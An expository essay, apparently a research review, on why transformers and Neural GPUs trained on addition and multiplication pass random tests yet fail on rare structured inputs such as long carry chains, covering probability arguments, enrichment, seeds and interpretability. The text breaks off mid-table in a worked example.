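# Searching for inputs that break transformers trained on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks

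## Why random tests miss rare inputs, and two explanations of failure

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols (tokens) and predicts the next one. The sequence passes through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the information at each position. Large language models are transformers, but researchers also train far smaller ones from scratch on a single kind of problem, such as adding numbers, sorting lists or counting symbols. These tasks are useful for studying errors because a short algorithm gives the right answer for every possible input, so researchers can generate unlimited problems and check the answers automatically.

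Addition is the usual example. The problem 555+446= enters as eight tokens, one for each digit or sign. The network writes its answer one digit at a time, and each digit is added to the input for the next prediction. It may start from the most significant digit (forward output) or from the units digit (reverse output). *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) scores an answer 1 if the whole output is correct and 0 otherwise, so 1011 in place of 1001 scores 0 even though three of its digits are correct. Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems that score 1.

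Trained networks often score close to 100 percent on a random test set, drawn from the same simple distribution as most of the training problems, but fail on inputs that share some structure. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) gave an early demonstration with a network that is not a transformer. It added more than 99 percent of long random numbers correctly but failed when a carry had to travel through many digits. A single-layer transformer gets 555+446 wrong, a sum in which a carry travels through every digit.

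A counterexample is an input that the network answers incorrectly. When a network fails on a family of such inputs, it may lack a step of the algorithm, or its training data may have contained too few examples of that kind, in which case adding more would fix the errors. These two explanations are harder to tell apart than they seem, partly for arithmetical reasons.

### How far a carry travels

Column addition starts at the units and moves left. In each column one adds the two digits and the incoming carry, writes the last digit of the total, and passes on a carry if the total reached 10. What a column can do depends on the sum of its own two digits, before any carry arrives:

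- If they sum to 8 or less, the column never passes on a carry, since an incoming 1 brings the total to 9 at most.
- If they sum to 10 or more, it always does.
- If they sum to exactly 9, it passes on a carry only if it receives one. Call this a sum-to-nine column.

With uniformly random digits there are 100 equally likely pairs. Of these, 45 sum to 8 or less, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45.

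Whether a column produces a carry depends on the column to its right only when its own two digits sum to 9. In 555+446, the units sum to 11 and start a carry, the tens and hundreds both sum to 9 and pass it on, and the answer is 1001. Changing the last 6 to a 4 makes the units sum to 9 as well, so no carry starts and the answer is 999, which means that changing one input digit has changed every digit of the output.

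A carry chain is a carry that starts in one column and passes through a run of columns immediately to its left whose digits each sum to nine. Several carries in a row can belong to more than one chain. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) illustrates this with the binary sum 0101 + 1111. All four columns produce a carry, but the sum contains two short chains, because the third column from the right is 1+1 and produces a carry whether or not it receives one. (That paper counts the starting column in a chain's length. The lengths here count only the columns the carry passes through.) Chain length matters for a network because it measures how far to the right of an answer digit the information that determines it can lie.

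The chance of a chain follows directly. The starting column must sum to 10 or more, with probability 0.45, and each of the next k columns must sum to 9, with probability 0.1 each. The digits are independent, so the chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through k sum-to-nine columns is

0.45 × 10⁻ᵏ.

In decimal, each extra column makes the chain ten times rarer. In binary, half of all columns sum to one and so transmit a carry, and a quarter start one, so the corresponding chance is 0.25 × 2⁻ᵏ. Long chains are therefore rare in binary too, but less so than decimal chains of the same length.

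### What 10,000 random tests contain

When two 10-digit numbers are added, a carry chain that passes through at least 5 sum-to-nine columns can start in any of the lowest five columns. A chain that starts higher has too few columns above it. These five cases are mutually exclusive, because a column cannot both sum to 9 and start a carry. The probability is therefore 5 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, or about one problem in 44,000.

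A test set of 10,000 random problems contains 0.225 such sums on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0000225)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.80, so a network that gets every one of these sums wrong will still show no errors from that cause on about four test sets in five. Yet more than two quadrillion of the 10²⁰ ordered pairs of 10-digit strings belong to this class.

The general formula needs only the probability p of the failing class and the number N of independent tests. The chance of missing the class altogether is

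(1 − p)ᴺ, which for small p is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ.

To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one member, N must be about 3/p, which here means 133,000 tests. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 random tests with no errors are still compatible, at the usual 5 percent level, with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which is thirteen times the frequency of the chains in question. If the network fails on only some members of the class, p shrinks in proportion.

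The table repeats the calculation for other chain lengths in 10-digit sums.

| Sum-to-nine columns passed (at least) | Probability per random sum | Expected number in 10,000 tests | Share of such test sets with none | Expected number in 10 million training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 31 | practically 0 | 31,000 |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 7% | 2,700 |
| 5 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.225 | 80% | 225 |
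| 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.018 | 98% | 18 |
| 9 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000045 | over 99.999% | 0.0045 |

The last column shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Training problems usually come from the same distribution as the random test, so inputs too rare to appear in the test are also rare in training. With batches of 64 examples, a chain through 5 or more columns appears in roughly one batch in 700. A chain through all nine will most likely never appear.

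Researchers can avoid this difficulty with a structured test, a set of problems they build or search for so that all share a property random sampling rarely produces. If the network fails on the whole class, one structured problem exposes a failure that would take 133,000 random ones to find. Zhou and colleagues run both kinds of test. Their easy-carry test draws the two operands independently at random, and their hard-carry test uses only sums with the longest carry chain their length permits, such as 381+619=1000. The weakness of a structured test is that somebody has to guess the structure or search for it, and the formula doesn't help with that.

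A good structured test also needs cases where the same pattern appears without its usual effect. Suppose a network has learned the rule that a long run of columns that sum to nine always receives a carry. It will answer every long-chain problem correctly but fail on sums like 555+444, where no carry enters the run.

### Average error and worst-case error

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of theoretical limits by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), defines the average error as the expected gap between the network's output and the right one over the training distribution, and the worst-case error as the largest gap over all inputs. Under exact-match scoring, the average error is the probability of failure, and the worst-case error is 1 if even one counterexample exists. Random tests estimate the average error but give almost no information about the worst case. Yuan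 and colleagues expect a two-humped pattern from transformers on discrete tasks, with a great many exact answers and a few severe failures where a small change of input flips the output. They give carries as an example of where this happens.

For addition, the gap between the average case and the worst case is unusually wide, and people who design adders have long made use of it. *Fast Arithmetic in Algorithmic Self-Assembly* (2013) describes an adder built from tiles that assemble themselves. If a column's two bits agree, its outgoing carry can be determined at once, but if they differ, it depends on the carry from the column below. Adding random n-bit numbers takes on the order of log n steps on average, because the longest run of columns with differing bits is typically about that long. The worst case takes on the order of n steps. In decimal, the carry depends on the column below only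 when the two digits sum to nine, so the runs are shorter still. The longest is typically about one column in a random 10-digit sum and about two in a random 100-digit sum.

An adder can therefore score very well on random tests even if it checks only a few columns to decide each carry. Suppose it uses the k columns immediately below, and assumes no carry if every one of them sums to 9. It errs exactly when some chain passes through k columns or more, so the table's second column also gives its error rate. On random 10-digit sums it scores about 96.4 percent with k = 2, 99.7 percent with k = 3 and 99.998 percent with k = 5. Its worst-case error is 1 in all three cases. Nobody could tell the k = 5 adder from a correct one using a random test set alone.

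### Missing steps, undersampling and sporadic errors

A failure shows a *missing step* when the correct answer for some class of inputs depends on an intermediate value, and the trained network computes nothing equivalent to that value. For example, the truncated adder computes no value that depends on whether a carry is arriving from beyond its reach.

A failure on a class of inputs is due to *undersampling* if the same architecture and training method would handle that class with more examples of it in the training data.

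A *sporadic error* occurs when the network has learned the step but carries it out incorrectly on scattered inputs. Such a network might get 555+446 right but an ordinary sum wrong, and the sums it gets wrong would have no property in common. If the error rate stays flat as carry chains grow longer, a missing carry step is an unlikely cause.

The first two definitions can both apply to the same failure. "Missing step" describes the trained network, while "undersampling" is a claim about what training on different data would have produced. A network may well lack a step because its training data rarely required it, and then both descriptions are true. The more informative distinction is whether more data would supply the missing step.

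The step may be missing for one of two reasons. Either the architecture cannot represent it, so no setting of the weights computes the value, or the architecture can represent it but training did not find such weights. In the second case, the data may not have favored the right weights over others, or the optimizer may have failed to reach them even though the data did favor them.

Zhou and colleagues reach much the same division by considering when transformers succeed. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to give correct answers on inputs longer than any in training (length generalization) if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to represent the solution for all lengths. That representation must be simple, meaning that it can be written as a short program in a language they built for the purpose. The training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program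 fits them but fails elsewhere. A truncated adder is the sort of shorter program that the data must rule out, and random operands do so only very weakly. They offer the conjecture as a description of behaviour and do not claim that trained weights resemble their programs.

### Carry lookahead, and what a transformer of fixed depth can compute

The architecture may explain the failures. Column addition is sequential, since the carry into the tenth column depends on the nine columns before it, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long the numbers are. With forward output, where the leading digit comes first, the model must also work out the carries before it writes anything, because the first digit can depend on the units, as in 999 + 2 = 1001.

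But addition does not have to run in sequence. Carry lookahead, a technique from the design of electronic and mechanical adders, resolves all the carries together:

1. Each column works out two bits from its own digits: gᵢ, which is 1 if column i sums to 10 or more, and pᵢ, which is 1 if it sums to 9.
2. For each column j and each column i below it, a separate check finds whether a carry starts at i and every column in between hands it on.
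3. Column j receives a carry if any of its checks succeeds.
4. Each column adds its incoming carry to its digit sum and keeps the last digit.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula for the carry into column j:

cⱼ = OR over all i < j of (gᵢ AND pᵢ₊₁ AND … AND pⱼ₋₁).

Four stages are enough for numbers of any length because everything within a stage happens at once. The time stays constant, but the number of checks grows to about n²/2 for n digits.

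Theorists classify such computations by the circuits they need. The class AC⁰ contains problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a constant number of stages, where each gate can have any number of inputs and the total number of gates is polynomial in the input length. TC⁰ also allows gates that detect whether a majority of their inputs are 1. The formula above shows that addition is in AC⁰, and therefore in TC⁰. These classes also limit what constant-depth transformers can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if they store each number in a constant number of bits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives a limit of AC⁰ for constant precision and TC⁰ for precision that grows with the input, even when the network's width is polynomial.

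An upper bound on what transformers can compute may include addition without proving that any transformer can add. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer can add any two n-digit numbers written with the most significant digit first. At constant precision, it needs a width of order n², the same order as the number of checks in lookahead. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, constant width is enough. By contrast, the paper shows that a constant-precision transformer of fixed depth needs a size that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length to add a long list of numbers or to multiply.

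Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, list multi-digit addition among the things that transformers of finite depth and precision cannot compute. As stated, this conflicts with the theorems of Feng and colleagues. The survey bases the claim on a TC⁰ upper bound, which does not support it because addition is within TC⁰. Their stronger argument is that approximation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps a network composes, so a long cascade of carries should be fragile. This concern is reasonable for a network that imitates the pencil method, but it has much less force against lookahead, where a chain through nine columns takes no more stages than a chain through one.

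Attention is well suited to finding carries. A column receives a carry if the nearest lower column that does not sum to 9 sums to 10 or more. Zhou and colleagues use this rule in a program for forward addition, written in their language, where each line compiles to at most one transformer layer and loops are impossible. The program counts the columns that do not sum to 9 and uses the count to match each column that starts a carry with the column where that carry stops. For the columns in between, it uses the digits already written. If the digit just written received a carry and the next column sums to 9, the next column must have received one too. The reverse-output program is much shorter because it can determine each carry from the previous column's sum and the digit just written, without resolving anything in advance.

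These results establish that some constant depth and some width are enough, but not that one layer is enough or that training finds the weights. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, give direct evidence on whether training finds them. They trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on binary addition and other tasks, with up to 65,536 training examples and five seeds per setting. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and data order. The networks learned to add only at small input sizes, although addition lies in both circuit classes. At larger sizes, accuracy kept rising with more data and varied widely between seeds. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is learning, not what the architecture can express.

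Their results on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) are starker. With 8-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, the five runs' accuracy on their own training sample ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 percent. There are only 256 different 8-bit strings, so a lack of storage or examples is very unlikely to explain the failure.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to retrain on enriched data, meaning training data to which researchers have deliberately added examples of the rare class. The logic comes from language processing. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models that failed on a specially built challenge set, trained them further on a small sample of it, and measured them again on both the original test and the challenge set. If the gap between the two scores closes and performance on the original test holds,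 the original data lacked variety. If nothing changes, they attribute the weakness to the model. In a third outcome, the gap closes at least partly, but performance on the original test falls.

All three outcomes occurred in models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentences padded with an irrelevant "and true is true", one model closed over 90 percent of the gap after further training on 100 examples. On misspelled sentences, further training brought no substantial gain. On a set meant to test numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the gap entirely, which is suspicious because so few examples are unlikely to teach that skill. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80 percent on that set. For instance, over a third of its examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the same label. The model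 had probably learned the quirks of the set. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also warns that fine-tuning a question-answering model on a challenge set may fit it to the artifacts of that set.

In arithmetic, Zhou and colleagues enrich the training data with balanced carry sampling. They first draw the length of the carry chain uniformly between 0 and the length of the problem, then draw a random problem that contains a chain of that length. Networks with forward output failed the hard-carry test when trained on random operands but succeeded when trained this way. This is strong evidence for undersampling as the explanation, at least for their networks, whose inputs also included position labels to help match up the digits.

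Enrichment can mislead whether it fails or works. When it fails, the data may have included too few added examples, or the optimizer may be stuck as it was on parity. When it works, the network may have learned only a larger table of special cases, with one entry for each starting column and chain length. In 10-digit addition a complete table has just 45 entries, and a network that holds all of them adds correctly at that length. Lookahead is also such a table, organized so that it extends to any number of digits. But if the enriched data skip some combinations of start and length, the network can be wrong on exactly those, and a test set built by the same recipe will skip them too. Data enriched only with carries, and not with runs of sum-to-nine columns that receive none, can also teach the false rule that every long run gets a carry, which a random test would almost never expose.

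A sharper version is to enrich the training data with carry chains up to one length and test on longer ones. For example, one could train on 10-digit sums with many chains through up to 5 columns and none longer, then test on chains through 6 to 9. Success would be hard to explain by a table. Failure is less informative, because an adder with a reach of six columns fits all the training data perfectly. It shows which kind of solution training favored, but not what the architecture could do. The numbers should also stay the same length, so that the test doesn't mix long chains with unfamiliar positions. If length does change, comparing easy and hard carries can separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues found that forward-output networks trained on random operands coped with longer numbers when the carries were easy and failed when they were hard, so the extra digits were not the main cause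 of failure.

Researchers can instead hold the data fixed and change the architecture. If adding a second layer turns failure into success on the same examples, the one-layer network presumably could not represent the step, or could represent it only in a form that training does not reach. These explanations are hard to separate because an added layer changes both how training proceeds and what the network can express. A wider or deeper network can also store a bigger lookup table. Results with a single design are therefore weak evidence about transformers in general, and Altabaa and colleagues found that no one method of encoding positions allowed length generalization on all their tasks. They also found that small transformers failed to learn whether a given edge exists in a graph until the training signal covered every edge instead of only the final answer, a change that required neither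 more examples nor a new architecture.

Comparing seeds requires only computing time. Suppose twenty runs share the architecture and the data, and one of them passes the structured test. Then the architecture can represent the step, and the data were sufficient at least once. Undersampling could still explain the other failures, because enrichment might raise one success in twenty to twenty in twenty. If every run fails, that proves little, since the right weights may exist but be hard to reach. The result also depends on what counts as a pass. Altabaa and colleagues call a size solved when the best of five seeds exceeds 90 percent, which is reasonable for asking what is learnable, but an adder with a short reach can also exceed 90 percent on random operands. Anyone who picks the best of many seeds on a small structured test needs to retest it on fresh structured problems, because some of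 its margin will be luck.

The wrong answers are also evidence, because a truncated algorithm predicts both which inputs fail and what the network will write. If the algorithm looks back only one column for a carry, 555+446 comes out as 0901, because the tens column gets its carry from the units, but the hundreds column has only a sum-to-nine column below it and assumes no carry. If it looks back two columns, the answer is 0001. If a network repeatedly produces one of these patterns on new problems, a missing step explains its errors far better than sporadic misfiring does. Some agreement will arise by chance, though, because a network that has the digit sums right and only the carries in doubt has few possible wrong answers (three, if two carries are in doubt). A table that covers only short carry chains also makes the same mistakes as a truncated rule. The pattern does not show why the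 step is missing either, and enriched data may still repair a network whose errors fit the truncated rule perfectly.

Finally, researchers can inspect the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a value, such as the carry into the fourth column, from the network's internal signals. Ablation removes part of a signal, and activation patching replaces it with the signal from another input. For example, researchers could run the network on 555+446 and 555+444, copy the signal at a single position from the second run into the first, and see whether the leading digit changes from 1 to 0. If it does, the answer depends on that signal.

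A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and one with enough capacity may compute the carry from the digits itself. Failing to find a value does not prove that the network lacks it, since the value may be spread across many positions in a form nobody thought to look for. Ablation sends later layers signals unlike any they received in training, so the resulting errors may come from those signals rather than from the loss of the ablated part. The choice of inputs matters here as much as it does in testing. If researchers trace a carry mechanism on random sums, almost all the carry chains they observe pass through two columns or fewer, and a mechanism that works on those may do nothing on a chain of seven.

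## The Neural GPU: long carries and zero-padded numbers

The Neural GPU is a convolutional, recurrent network that predates the transformer and has no attention. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, designed it to learn an algorithm from only problems and their correct answers. The network writes the symbols of a problem into a row of cells, each of which holds a list of numbers. At every step it recomputes each cell from that cell and its close neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere, which makes it a kind of cellular automaton. For a problem of n symbols, it runs n steps and then reads the answer off the cells.

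The amount of computation therefore grows with the length of the numbers. Two d-digit operands and a plus sign make 2d + 1 symbols, so a carry has 2d + 1 steps to propagate, and the concern about fixed-depth networks doesn't apply.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples for each length. Their best models made no errors when adding or multiplying random 2,000-bit numbers, but only a few of the 729 runs in a typical search generalized that far.

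### Where the carry stops

In 2016 Price and colleagues trained larger Neural GPUs and studied how they failed. Their addition models handled nearly all long random sums, but the binary models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 steps, and most decimal models became unreliable after 6 steps.

The rarity of long carries in training explains the decimal limit fairly well. If the decimal training set was the same size as Kaiser and Sutskever's, it contained about five chains through five or more sum-to-nine columns and probably none through seven. By the same calculation, the longest binary chain in training was around 15 columns, so the binary models handled carries a little longer than nearly all those in their training data. Their limit is closer to the length of the training numbers, which had 20 digits and so could not contain a longer carry.

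Price and colleagues then added sums with long carries to the training data. The new models usually handled carries of 20 steps but not 30. If that result covers the decimal models as well as the binary ones, the decimal failures between 7 and 20 steps came from having too few such sums in the training data, because adding more fixed them.

The failure at 30 is harder to explain this way. Models of this kind handle random 100-digit numbers, so the extra digits alone shouldn't cause it. The network also gets more time for longer sums, with 41 steps for 20 digits and 61 for 30, so a rule fast enough to move a carry across the shorter sum should be fast enough for the longer one. A network that had learned to pass a carry from each column to the next shouldn't start failing soon after 20. These models seem to have learned something with a limited reach, which could be a set of memorized patterns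 or a genuine carry signal that fades as it moves. We can't tell which from the wrong answers alone.

Fading is plausible because the cells hold continuous values, so small errors can build up over many steps. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) replaced the network's smooth activation functions with clipped ones that reach their extreme values exactly. When they put the smooth functions back, the models still fit the training set easily but did poorly at multiplying 200-bit numbers. This result is consistent with the idea that long computations need clean signals, but it is indirect evidence about carries.

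### 1,121 seeds

Price and colleagues also trained one decimal addition model with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each trained model's error rate crossed 50 percent. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 percent of the models and at least 33 digits for another 5.5 percent, with almost none in between. It reached 52 digits for about 1 percent of the models and 112 for the best one.

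I would be hard to get this split from random variation around a single solution.

The training runs seem to have produced two different kinds of solution. Memorized cases can't explain the rarer kind, because the training numbers had 20 digits and no training example could contain a carry of length 33. Those models must somehow pass a carry along.

The architecture can therefore represent a carry that travels at least five times as far as any in training, and the training data were good enough for some runs to learn this. The other 94 percent of runs didn't learn such long carries because training found a different solution. Even the best model was wrong half the time at around 112 digits, so none of the runs learned addition exactly.

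More seeds are not a practical remedy. Price and colleagues roughly extrapolated the successful models' results and estimated that a model good for 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs. (A power law through the three figures above gives a few million, which is hardly more encouraging.)

Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, examined how a working carry step behaves inside a more recent relative of the Neural GPU. They trained cellular automata to add 4-bit and 8-bit numbers laid out on a two-dimensional grid. They supervised only the output cells, so the training did not specify how to move a carry. They then recorded when each output bit settled on its correct value. Bits with no carry settled after 6 to 9 steps, and bits at the end of an 8-bit chain settled after 33 to 35, a delay of about 3.5 steps for each bit of the chain.

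To check that the answer depended on this wave, they set one channel of the hidden signal to zero throughout the computation. In one 8-bit model, 90 percent of the sums without a carry stayed correct, but only 18 percent of those with a carry chain of three or more bits did. In a second model, the figures were 90 and 0 percent. The 90 percent is rough because only ten of the 8-bit test sums had no carry, but the contrast is large. It is much better evidence of a carry step than a high test score.

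But these adders are not exact. Zhechev and Walas ran two 8-bit models on all 65,536 pairs of inputs and found 7 errors in one and 6 in the other, so a network can have the step and still make occasional errors. Freivalds and Liepins had seen something similar in their improved Neural GPU, where most models made a few mistakes on short multiplications, sometimes on problems from the training set. They did not know why, and a shortage of examples does not easily explain errors on problems the model was trained on.

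### Two times two, with 99 zeros in front

Decimal multiplication was harder to train, but Price and colleagues got it to work reliably by teaching larger models to multiply in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. One resulting model made errors on fewer than 1 percent of random pairs of 100-digit numbers. It did much worse on very symmetric numbers and on products that require long carries. Price and colleagues tested long carries with pairs whose product is 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1.

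The Neural GPU also failed on some very easy products. It answered 2 × 2 correctly, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. With the same padding, its output for 2 × 1 ended in 7 and had a block of stray digits, mostly sixes, about forty places to the left. It answered padded 1 × 1 and 3 × 5 correctly. One trained model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded single digits.

A random test would never find these errors. The chance that two random 100-digit strings both begin with 99 zeros is 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

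Models trained with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, and Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several models would remove the problem. Averaging works when the models' mistakes are unrelated, because most models then produce the correct digit and the rest produce different wrong ones. Kaiser and Sutskever had already found that averaging the outputs of five models almost always gave perfect generalization on binary tasks. Padded pairs may require more than five models. If each model failed independently on 38 percent of pairs, at least three of five would fail on the same pair about 28 percent of the time, and the average would be right on those pairs only where the wrong digits differed.

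Long carries were different, because all the models failed on them consistently, and averaging cannot help when every model makes the same mistake.

The scattered failure on zero-padded numbers seems to be roughly noise. Leading zeros add no new intermediate value to the calculation, so a model that can multiply 2 by 2 and can also multiply 100-digit numbers has most of what it needs to handle padded ones. Training left the model's behaviour on long runs of zeros undetermined, so that behaviour varied from seed to seed. Adding padded examples to the training data would probably help, which would make this a case of undersampling, with errors that look sporadic from one pair of numbers to the next.

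A failure shared by every seed doesn't by itself show that the models are missing a step, because all the seeds trained on the same kind of data and a gap in that data would also produce a shared failure. The failure at length 30 after training on carries of length 20 is better evidence for a missing step. The rare seeds that got past 33 suggest that the network can represent the solution but training seldom finds it.

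### Training on the steps of the calculation

A model trained only on sums and their answers has to discover carrying without seeing the intermediate steps. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) train an agent on those steps. The agent is a small network that moves around an unlimited grid. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, updates its internal state, writes a symbol, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. It learns from traces of a hand-built expert program that does schoolbook arithmetic on the same grid. Each trace records what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state, so the agent still has to discover that there is a carry to remember.

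The fuller version, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), used 25 traces for binary addition and 250 for decimal addition, with operands of at most 3 digits. For binary and decimal multiplication, it used 100 and 10,000 traces, with operands of at most 5 digits. The best agents made no errors up to the testing limits of 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. The tests included ten random pairs and, because the Neural GPU had failed on symmetric inputs, every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777…7 and 444…4. Adding two 5,000-digit strings of nines takes about 50 million steps, and the agent had to match the expert's every write and move.

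For addition, however, repeated digits don't test long carries. If the two digits sum to 9, every column does, including the units, so no carry starts. If they sum to 10 or more, every column starts its own carry. Either way, no carry passes through a column that sums to 9. The random pairs don't test long carries either, because in ten random decimal sums of 5,000 digits, the longest carry typically passes through about four columns.

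The stronger evidence comes from proofs. Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite table of states and transitions from the trained networks and proved that the extracted programs add and multiply correctly for all operands, including those with long carries or leading zeros, which the Neural GPU handled poorly. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, using software to check the individual transitions. The proofs apply to the extracted programs. Extending them to the networks requires an assumption, for instance that a network's internal state never drifts far enough to change the extracted table, and Papazov and colleagues have only experimental support for this.

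A carry through 30 columns almost never appears in the training data of a network trained on whole sums. With the richer supervision, an agent learns to work column by column, so a long carry is the same short routine repeated 30 times, and sums of two or three digits already contain that routine. This removes much of the undersampling problem, provided the agent's memory of the carry doesn't degrade.

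The agents' success doesn't show that the Neural GPU would have learned exact addition from better data of the kind it was trained on. The agents learned from traces, and they also have an external grid to write on and can take as many steps as they need. The choice of network matters less, since two standard recurrent networks reached the same limits on binary arithmetic when trained on the same sort of traces.

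*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) comes closer to changing only the supervision. Wei trained a cellular automaton with 321 parameters on single correct steps of binary multiplication, and it made no errors on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. But it rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which stops small errors from accumulating, and it starts from a grid that already holds the product of every pair of bits. The tests also used only random pairs, at most 200 for each length, so they are weak evidence of how the automaton would handle the kind of structured inputs on which the Neural GPU failed.

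Training on traces does not guarantee the right answer either. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty controllers that reproduce every expert trace within the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. For binary addition, such a controller needs 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. Several of their networks were large enough to have learned one, yet five of the six larger configurations for each binary task passed the long tests. It is not known why gradient descent tends to avoid the faulty controllers. They also note that their main experiments varied the training schedule with a single seed, so it is unclear whether results would be any more consistent across 1,121 agents than they were across 1,121 Neural GPUs.

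## Transformers that add numbers of fixed length

A Neural GPU runs more steps on longer numbers, but a one-layer transformer gets only one round of attention for each digit it writes, however far a carry has to travel. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add 5-digit numbers and worked out how it does so. The network has three attention heads (separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) and writes the leading digit first. They trained it on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, and it gets about 99 percent of sums right.

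Quirke and Barez ablated the network's signals at one token position after another to find out which ones matter. None of the signals from before the equals sign mattered. The network computes the answer at six positions, one digit at each. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the two digits of that column. When they replaced this head's output with its average, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. The other two heads cover the next two columns to the right, where a carry could come from, and doing the same to either of them raised the loss only to 0.08.

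The feed-forward layer then turns the three results into a digit. There are only 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the layer has memorized all of them, though they did not test this.

### How 555+446 becomes 0901

In a follow-up, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, describe the one-layer network with two computations for each column, whose digits are a and b:

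- The sum modulo 10 is the last digit of a + b.
- The single-column carry is 1 if a + b is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

Each answer digit is the column's sum modulo 10 plus the single-column carry from the column to its right, again modulo 10. For 555+446 this gives:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Sum modulo 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
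| Single-column carry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry from the column to the right | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Answer digit | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The tens and hundreds columns should each carry a 1, but the digits in each add up to only 9, so their single-column carries are 0. The answer comes out as 0901 instead of 1001.

This account understates the network's ability. In the original paper's version of the algorithm, each answer digit also depends on whether the column to its right sums to 9 and the column beyond that produces a carry. That rule reaches two columns and gives 0001 for 555+446. It also fits the low loss Quirke and Barez observed on 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9, and the high loss on 445+555=1000, where it passes through two.

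The error rate supports the same conclusion. A network limited to the two computations would get about 17 percent of random 5-digit sums wrong. With the extra check, it errs only when a carry passes through two or more sum-to-nine columns, which happens in 1.35 percent of random sums. Quirke and colleagues later trained a one-layer network of this kind that failed on 12,621 questions per million, or 1.26 percent. If those questions were random, the inability to carry through two or more sum-to-nine columns explains nearly all of its errors.

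So the network is missing the step that would compute a value based on carries from further away. A second one-layer network, trained with a different seed and optimizer, had the same strengths and weakness. It is harder to explain why the step is missing.

### More data, more heads, or another layer

Quirke and Barez had already made long carries more frequent in the training data to speed up training, so a shortage of examples may not explain the errors. When Quirke and colleagues increased the share of such examples, the one-layer network learned faster, but its final loss was no lower.

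They tried several other changes:

- Four or five heads in the single layer, instead of three, did not reduce the loss.
- Spelling out "equals" in place of the sign, which gives the network more positions to compute in before it has to write the first digit, did not help either.
- Two layers with two heads each did not help.
- Two layers with three heads each did, and this was the smallest design that reduced the loss significantly.

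With the same seed and number of digits, the one-layer network made 12,621 errors per million after 30,000 training steps, while a two-layer network made none after 15,000.

This is fairly good evidence that undersampling isn't the whole explanation. Extra examples of the rare class did not teach the small network the missing step, and a larger network learned it from the same kind of data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. A network with two layers and two heads failed, so the number of heads matters too, and a larger network may be easier to train. Quirke and Barez assume that the original failure came from a lack of time and computing resources inside the small model.

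### A carry with three values

Quirke and colleagues found that their two-layer networks, which also write the leading digit first, start by giving each column one of three values: *yes* if its digits sum to 10 or more, *no* if they sum to 8 or less, and *uncertain* if they sum to 9.

A second rule removes the uncertainty. A column's resolved carry is yes if its own value is yes, or if its own value is uncertain and the resolved carry of the column to its right is yes. Otherwise it is no. No carry can enter the units column, so a units column that sums to 9 counts as no.

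Take 25846 + 44157 = 70003.

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 8 + 1 | 4 + 5 | 6 + 7 |
| Sum modulo 10 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-valued carry | no | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | yes |
| Resolved carry | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
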